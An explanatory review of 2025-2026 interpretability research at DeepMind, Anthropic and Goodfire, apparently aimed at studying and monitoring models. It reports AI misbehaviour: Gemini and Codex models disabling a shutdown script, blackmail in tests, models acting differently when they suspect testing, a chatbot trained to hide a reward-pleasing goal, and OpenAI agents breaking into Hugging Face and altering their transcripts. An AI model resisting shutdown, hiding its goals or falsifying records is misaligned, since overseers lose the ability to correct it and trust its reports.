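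Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, and the model learns to depend on it. Casademunt and Juang wanted to prevent this without changing the data. After several failures, including an attempt to remove the unwanted concept from the gradients, they found they could instead remove the concept's directions from the model's activations. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

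Anthropic's staff supervised trainees too. Jack Lindsey, a lead author of Anthropic's 2025 circuit papers, supervised a MATS project led by Christina Lu that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of trying things, the group noticed that the direction along which its data varied most seemed to represent this character. The group only then asked the practical question of whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak.

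Labs shaped what these researchers worked on. But the trainees had joined a programme to be supervised, so their choices are weak evidence about people who had only read DeepMind's announcement.

Research on models with deliberately planted faults, known as model organisms, drew on a similar mixture of sources. Google DeepMind notes that Hua and colleagues trained open models on invented documents to study the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic had used the same technique to give a chatbot a hidden goal. The technique suits outsiders because it lets them reproduce, in a model they can access, behaviour that otherwise appears mainly in private models.

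The evidence on low-compute probes mostly supported DeepMind's decision, with one partial exception. Nguyen and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder latents seemed better than the alternatives at spotting personal information in text, but were outperformed on English text alone.

### The pragmatic vision

Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now wanted to do as much as it could to help AGI (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work) go well, through work that would pay off within about ten years. It no longer considered this mechanistic interpretability. Previously, it had used a model's internals only to understand the model. Now it would consider any project that either used the internals or tried to understand the model, including steering a model without understanding it, or understanding one just by reading what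 it writes.

The team recommends that a project start from a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future systems. Researchers can't test those systems yet, so they need a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. Here are some of its examples:

| Goal for future models | Proxy task on current models |
|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Find such behaviour in a current model and suppress it |
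| Identify hidden goals | Train a model to have a known goal, and ask researchers who haven't been told it to find it |
| Detect deception | Detect lies that arise naturally, such as when a model is asked whether it faked its tests |
| Control what fine-tuning teaches | Train on data that always contains a misleading cue, and keep the model from learning it |

Proxy tasks are nearly the same as the downstream tasks of the March experiments, except that they must be connected to a safety goal. They can also mislead, as in the team's example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss real deception.

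The evidence should also be about behaviour. According to the team, showing that a latent has causal effects and a description that mentions testing is weak evidence. It is better to show that steering with a vector made from prompts about testing makes a model more likely to resort to blackmail.

Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. In the essay's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team then subtracted a direction for this awareness, computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

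The team followed its own advice when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model had to solve maths problems in a computer terminal, and learned partway through that it would be shut down before it finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. Because this answered their question, they never looked at its activations.

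That settles the matter fairly well for this model in this situation. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind couldn't examine those models because they are private.

The team recommends a time limit for projects that begin from curiosity. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and advises researchers to stop every few days and ask what they have found. When the time is up, they should look for a proxy task that confirms their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, for another fixed period. Otherwise, they should drop it.

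### A verdict on 2024

The team applied the same standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress with reconstruction error and sparsity. Zero error would have been wonderful but unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller, nonzero error meant for an autoencoder's usefulness. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. He thought the team learned far more once it asked what the technique could do.

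It concluded, much as Nanda had told Marks in March, that autoencoders are good for discovery but not for studying a concept researchers already have in mind. One of its examples of discovery is a MATS project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using autoencoders to study why models make things up. They came across latents that fired on the name of a person or thing only if the model could recall facts about it, and others that fired only if it couldn't. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts about an unfamiliar name, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

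This judgement is fair to the 2024 research, including the team's own, because the new designs helped little in the later MIT probing study. But the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Fewer of the behaviours the team now wanted to study existed in 2024, so it would have had fewer good proxy tasks.

### What it would mean for outsiders

Google DeepMind doesn't consider toy models or very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, good places for open-ended exploration, because discoveries there may not carry over to the most capable models. It would still support such a project given a convincing case. Outside researchers' best-known work of 2022 and 2023, including the studies of the indirect-object circuit and of the network that learned addition on a circle, used these kinds of models. Outsiders who adopted DeepMind's standard would have to give up much of what had let them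 take part in the field cheaply.

The team argues that its approach suits outsiders because simple techniques need less computing power. The shutdown study supports this. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could do similar research by reading the chain of thought of an open reasoning model.

But some of the most promising material is private. DeepMind's researchers searched transcripts from the reinforcement learning stage of Gemini 3 Pro's training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They found some awareness of being tested and some apparent frustration, such as the line "My trust in reality is fading". They also attribute part of the success of Lindsey's team to its early access to Anthropic's new models and data. Under this programme, outsiders would depend on the labs less for techniques and more for material to study.

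Some researchers kept working on very small models anyway. In January 2026, the forum post *AlgZoo* presented a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each.

### Objections to the essay

In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that thinking about impact in this way leads to important science. He argued that the biggest discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can say in advance what they will be good for. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how his theory would change the world before inventing it, and considering only plans that might work within ten years.

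Rohin Shah, who is thanked in the essay for being right early on about many of its points, answered that nearly all progress in the world comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticising. In the discussion that followed, Ngo said he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and less that just tried to engineer safer models. He had a particular reason to regret the change, because he counted mechanistic interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

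Google DeepMind's interpretability team had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much basic science the field needs, but they thought researchers already did more of it than its value justified, because they enjoy it. They concluded that one more researcher would do more good by being pragmatic. This argument depends on what most researchers were doing, and the team had admitted that it found this hard to tell.

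DeepMind's best example also didn't follow the method it recommends. Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 began when he wondered what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. He told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks helpful for checking a final result, but not during the research. DeepMind replied that his group had unusually good judgement and access to little-studied subjects, so other people would need stricter rules. That may be true, but it's a reason to be cautious about telling everyone else to work differently from the group that produced the result.

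Other critics feared that the approach would neglect understanding. Methods that use a model's internals usually take more work than prompting. If researchers also had to beat prompting on a practical measure, they would drop projects that taught them something about the model but didn't improve the score, and eventually only results that happened to beat prompting would remain.

The essay answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a model's hidden goal, or predict that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving and then test the prediction. This works well for claims about behaviour, but less well for results like the 2021 account of induction heads, which advanced understanding but had no obvious practical use when it appeared. The essay still allows for such results, since it accepts any correct and non-trivial prediction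 as a test, provided that the subject matters for safety.

A third disagreement concerned model organisms. One commenter expected them to be more informative than the faults of current models, because future systems will be harder to test and may be hiding something. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret is", and letting it continue. A smarter model may notice the trick, so success on today's models is little evidence that the method will work on future ones. The commenter suggested training a model to be aware of the trick and testing the method on that model. DeepMind liked model organisms built to test one specific property, but doubted that freely exploring an artificial model would reveal much about real ones.

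Academics and other researchers also wrote longer responses. David Bau, an academic whose group had published influential work on editing facts in language models, replied with *In Defense of Curiosity*. Another post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, appeared on 5 December, within days of the essay.

The harshest comment criticized the whole community. The commenter thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, since "most people pivot quietly", but said that the field should reflect on its "genius worship culture", naming Chris Olah. The commenter argued that one approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The commenter is probably Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He or she claims to have left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda on which Hendrycks was the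 lead author.

Outsiders took up sparse autoencoders before Anthropic had settled on them, so worship of Olah is a poor explanation for the method's popularity, though his reputation probably helped his group's ideas spread. Outside researchers and lab staff also tested the method hard enough to find its faults within about two years. A reader who agreed with the criticism was surprised by how many others disagreed.

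### Sparse autoencoders after the decision

Research on sparse autoencoders continued, some of it with DeepMind's help. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the essay, a forum post announced Gemma Scope 2. The lab had stopped prioritizing improvements to autoencoders but was still making them easier for others to use.

Academics kept working on sparse autoencoder designs. In August 2025, Yao, Zhang and Du proposed *AdaptiveK*, an autoencoder that uses more latents for more complex inputs. They were still revising the paper in June 2026. Du also co-wrote *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which appeared in November in the proceedings of the NLP conference EMNLP.

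Other researchers used autoencoders to study data rather than language models. *Position*, the June 2025 defence of autoencoders as a tool for discovery, cites examples such as a method for generating hypotheses and a search for interpretable features in protein models. These projects fit DeepMind's view of what autoencoders are good for, but some began before the team published it.

Outside researchers were still studying sparse autoencoders in late 2026, after DeepMind had abandoned the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, examines whether autoencoders recover real features, whether people can interpret them and whether they are useful. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), from November, studies attribution graphs built from autoencoder latents. It's unclear how many more researchers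 would have worked on the method if DeepMind had continued with it.

### Comparing autoencoders with random ones

Some of this later work was more damaging than the 2025 results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good score on the usual measures shows that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful.

They began with artificial data, as Conjecture had in 2022, but made the task harder. Earlier tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while this one had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction, and about 20 were active in each example. The autoencoders were set to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per example. They ran the test once with equally common features and once with features whose frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one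 in 300,000.

| Design | Features recovered, equally common | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Even Matryoshka autoencoders missed more than 90% of the features when frequencies were uneven. Yet the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the first test, and all four explained about 71% in the second, which people would normally consider fairly good.

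The first test was close to the limit of what is possible. The rough formula in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with its unknown constant set to 1, gives 100 dimensions room for about 3,150 features that are each active once in 160 examples. TopK's almost perfect score shows that the task was possible, so the data can't explain why the other designs did worse. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

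In the second test, the autoencoders found almost only the most common features, so the low percentages somewhat understate how much they captured. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active. An autoencoder that finds them therefore describes a good part of what happens in a typical example. But it would miss rare features, such as one for deception, which often interest safety researchers.

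For real models, Korznikov and colleagues made a different comparison, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three kinds in which part of the network stayed random:

- In the first, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. Training could only affect when each latent fired and how strongly.
- In the second, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated a latent. Training could still adjust its threshold and its output direction.
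- In the third, the decoder's directions started out random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If the usual measures detect meaningful features, fully trained autoencoders should score much higher than these. They didn't:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
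| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Earlier researchers had randomised the language model and found that descriptions of the latents still scored well. This experiment instead randomises the autoencoder, leaves the model intact, and covers more than descriptions. Together, the two results make it very hard to treat a high score as proof that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

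The third kind of autoencoder is less random than it sounds, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to a quite different, learned direction. The encoder is also free to learn, so this autoencoder could pick up a fair amount of real structure, and it came close to a fully trained one on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders learn in much the same way, by making small adjustments to random starting directions.

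The researchers claim only that current measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and they recommend comparing every new design with the partly random versions. Outsiders can run this test themselves, since each autoencoder in the study took about 12 hours to train on a single high-end processor.

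## Natural language explanations, neurons again, and Anthropic's new priorities, 2026

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a few entries from a fixed list, and someone then has to work out what each entry means. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes activations in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to recover the activation from that description alone. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as an Anthropic Fellow. Before moving to Anthropic, Subhash Kantamneni led the MIT study that found sparse autoencoders no better than ordinary probes.

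### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt to describe an activation vector, which is inserted where a token's embedding would normally go. It outputs four or five short passages. The second, the activation reconstructor, is cut off at the layer the activation came from. It takes the passages as input, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

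If h is the original activation, z the text and R(z) the estimate, training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by backpropagating this error. Gradients don't pass through the verbaliser's choice of tokens, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. If their errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely.

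An untrained verbaliser produced nonsense, because language models aren't trained on inputs in which a mid-layer activation replaces a word. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model would have to keep track of to predict the next words. Opus had no access to the activations, so its summaries were informed guesses. After this training, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The first figure suggests that a plausible summary of the input can explain a fair share of the variance by itself, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that every claim in the text reflects something in the activation.

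| | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the activation is reduced to | Strengths of a few latents from a fixed list | Up to about 500 tokens of text |
| How the rebuilding works | Adds up the latents' directions | A shortened language model reads the text |
| How people interpret it | They study the texts that activate each latent | They read the explanation |
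| Typical failure | A concept has no latent | The text contains invented claims |
| Work per activation | One small calculation | Hundreds of generated tokens |

Anthropic's largest dictionary of 2024 had no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs. A verbaliser isn't limited to a fixed set of latents and can write any name it has learned. It may also pick up information that the model doesn't store as a direction, which a sparse autoencoder would miss. But Anthropic had valued the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's encoder, whereas a verbaliser is an entire language model and could make inferences that the original model never made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede this and call the method non-mechanistic. It describes one activation but not how the model computed it.

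The loss doesn't require the text to mean anything to people, either. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The team checked the final versions for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

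### Reading Claude before its release

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 for release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the explanations referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the explanations named the eventual language long before the switch and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

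The researchers suspected that the training data was faulty because someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is a strong case for the method, because it suggested an explanation nobody had thought of, which the researchers could then confirm separately in the training data.

The team also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. For the couplet about the starving rabbit from the 2025 circuit papers, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Opus's activation at the line break. About half the time, Opus ended the next line with a word that fitted the edit.

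A second test is more convincing because the edited text didn't contain the answer. A system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

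### Invented details

The explanations contain many false claims. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the claims with the input and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names or supposed quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, so longer training is unlikely to remove them.

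Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but safety researchers mostly want to know what the model inferred or intended, and they have no text to check those claims against. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a follow-up test, does not call even wildly implausible explanations false. If the input is a baking recipe and the explanation is about dogs, the explanation is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the activation had something to do with dogs.

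The Anthropic team recommends reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods. In one case, a user asked Opus to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

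### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model may suspect that it is being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning. To measure such suspicion, Anthropic's team took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that 16% of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions while coding, where Opus never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

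Since nobody can observe what the model suspects, the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered Opus towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts of eleven tests more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were too small to be strong evidence.

The absolute numbers are less informative. On a test in which Opus could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. On SWE-bench Verified, some explanations named the benchmark, but recognising a well-known set of coding problems is different from suspecting a trap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might detect awareness of testing too.

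### Looking for a hidden goal again

For a downstream task, the team returned to the chatbot that Anthropic had trained in 2025 to please reward models and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the chatbot and used tools on it. The auditor had to identify what caused the chatbot's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It couldn't search the chatbot's training data in the main comparison, and the team trained both the sparse and the natural language autoencoders on general text.

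According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed latents for individual habits but none for the idea of a reward model's preferences. In winning runs, the natural language explanations often described a habit as a known bias of reward models, and some named the fictional study that had taught the chatbot about these biases.

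This is a large advantage in the kind of comparison that sparse autoencoders kept losing in 2025. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers read activations from the layer where an earlier Anthropic study had located the relevant latent. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed its grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the previous rules had undervalued. The change is defensible, but it probably favours a tool that supplies such evidence.

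Access to data made a great difference. When the auditor could search only the texts from the first stage of training, which included the fictional study, it did well with search terms such as "reward model", and the explanations added nothing.

### What outsiders received

Anthropic released its training code and several trained natural language autoencoders for open models, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours for a single layer. A well-funded university group could afford that, and others can use the released versions. These are slow to run, and the team considers it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

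Researchers outside Anthropic also came up with the idea. Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same method at the same time, using reinforcement learning to train two models to rebuild activations. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design called a consistency lens. Others had trained models to answer questions about activations, but that training required examples with known answers. Anthropic, however, applied the method to its largest models and tested it in audits.

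Another Anthropic paper from that summer describes what it calls a global workspace. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of recent papers, reports that Anthropic used a method called the Jacobian lens to find a small set of concepts that a model can put into words. These concepts carry reasoning that takes several steps, while more automatic processing happens elsewhere. If that is right, a method that relies on words may miss part of what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise this possibility, and mention that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to name the backdoor's trigger.

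Anthropic also continued some work on sparse autoencoders. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included preliminary research by Anthropic Fellows on a new variant.

### Superposition reconsidered

Researchers adopted both sparse and natural language autoencoders because single neurons seemed too muddled to study. The usual explanation for this was superposition, an explanation Nick Cammarata had helped propose. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early evidence from image models, and that most neurons in current language models make sense as they are. Cammarata had worked on the curve detectors at OpenAI and was by then at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

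The original example of superposition was a circuit described in *Zoom In*, where InceptionV1 seemed to spread a clean car feature over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in 2019 and assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network does so. If he is right, the circuit didn't show superposition. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

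He also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars detects a V shape. He says he saw this within seconds of asking what the images had in common. This could explain why images generated to excite the neuron look so different, since the same shape can appear in a whisker pattern or a car bonnet. But an explanation found so easily after seeing the images is convincing only if it also predicts how the neuron responds to new ones.

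The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. So the network didn't need more neurons to make that layer interpretable. This doesn't quite prove that the original neurons weren't in superposition, because a change in architecture or training can also change how much superposition a network learns.

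Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In his small networks, the neurons covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for different types of car. This differs from the toy model of 2022, which suggests that unrelated features should share neurons in a smaller network.

He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training from one thing to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

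### What counts as one job

Cammarata's best-known estimate is that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Poles matter because neurons in many current models can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron multiplies two sums:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

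Here x is the input, g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g·x is 3, SiLU(g·x) is about 2.9, so the activation is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. Different kinds of input can produce the positive and negative extremes, so Cammarata counts the two extremes separately.

The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and it depends on several choices, including how weak an activation to consider. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether these are part of the same function. The auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very meaningful, and says he kept it because early readers wanted some indication of scale.

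Cammarata contrasts his estimate with two results from 2023, but those studies used different models and asked different questions:

| Study | How it judged neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | People read the strongest activations and looked for one rule that fitted at least 80% of them | About 35% interpretable in ordinary models with up to 40 layers |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One person rated examples from the whole range of strengths in a one-layer model | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
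| OpenAI, 2023 | A language model wrote descriptions, and the study scored how well they predicted activations | 1.7% by its most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Audits with newer tools, allowing small related offshoots | About 90% of poles have one main job |

In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The 2022 figure supports this, since it also came from a fairly lenient standard applied to strong activations and was already far above 1.7%.

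### Neurons as units of computation

Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The group included Cammarata and also Tom McGrath, who had solved the smallest case of the toy model exactly while at DeepMind.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each run of the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%.

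They then traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the neuron's firings by these connections. They call each group a mode. Because firings are grouped by their role in the computation, two firings on very different texts can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

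AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage made a neuron fire or was random text. In a harder test, the group switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

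The simulation test is the most persuasive of the three because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. That is a much harder test than telling a passage about Colorado from random text. The ablation result is limited because weak activations could be important for a rare behaviour but hardly affect the average loss. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are most accurate for strong firings and that some neurons are polysemantic.

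The residual stream still has superposition. An MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the directions that the neurons add to the stream would have to overlap even if every neuron had one clear meaning. The Goodfire results suggest that researchers can often avoid this problem by studying neurons, where the meanings are easier to separate.

### Enthusiasm, caution and an early test

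The warmest praise came from people who don't work on interpretability. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested on social media that the essay might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in his own essay, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, writing that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about neurons but wrong about what follows. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic, including Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders. Mowshowitz thought the work important but saw no reason to think it would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

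On 14 November, testingthewaters (2026) asked in the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which prompts the results covered. The writer recalls that in the 2021 framework paper, interpretability was meant to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. The writer also regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the methods would work on the labs' private models.

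Shone and Dunlap (2026), one of them an Anthropic Fellow, tested neurons in open models on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on 23 November. They selected neurons by their descriptions, the texts that activate them and their effect on the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. The detection result repeats the experience with sparse autoencoders. The steering result is more favourable, and neurons need neither a dictionary nor labelled data.

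Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Their posts appeared within two weeks of Goodfire's study and about six weeks of Cammarata's essay, so the work was probably under way before either and can't be counted as a lab following outsiders.

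### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. This aim was behind the framework paper, the sparse autoencoders and the attribution graphs. The team now concentrates on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

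The team's three main aims are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and continue basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. The natural language autoencoders had already helped with the first two aims, in measuring test awareness and searching for the faulty Russian examples.

Lindsey's team wants white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations, and Lindsey argues mostly that it is needed. Safety researchers often watch for trouble by reading a model's outputs and chain of thought, which works less well if more of the reasoning doesn't appear in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

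Models had also caused real incidents, including cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators have to find out why, and the answer can depend on what the model represented internally at the time.

An incident that July supports Lindsey's point about investigations better than his point about monitoring. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Nobody reported examining the main model's activations, and METR could no longer query that model. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running at the time,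 but the company says it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic's new tool isn't ready for routine monitoring either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider natural language autoencoders too slow to cover a whole training run. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need far less computing, so these older methods may have a role in the new programme.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

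| | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Complete reverse engineering | Full understanding of a network's mechanisms |
| When the work should pay off | Within about ten years | Now or in 6 to 18 months, for the safety work |
| Main reasons | Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, and new behaviour worth studying | Misbehaviour in current models, and chains of thought that may reveal less |
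| Use of the chain of thought | Among the first things to try | A method that may become less reliable |
| Basic science | Within a time limit, then confirmed on a proxy task | One of the team's three subjects |

Both labs moved from seeking complete explanations towards working on problems in current models. They disagree more about methods. Google DeepMind starts with the chain of thought and prompting, as it did in its shutdown study. Anthropic expects that kind of evidence to get worse, so it wants internal methods working before then. The two positions are compatible if the chain of thought is still informative today, but they lead the labs to invest in different methods.

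DeepMind and Anthropic also check progress differently. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of DeepMind's approach, accepts proxy tasks but objects that the lab never explained how researchers would notice when a task had stopped reflecting the goal behind it. Anthropic avoids part of this problem when it investigates a real incident, because it is trying to explain the current model's behaviour directly. But it has the same problem when it trains a chatbot with a hidden goal and treats success at finding that goal as a sign that its tools will work on other models.

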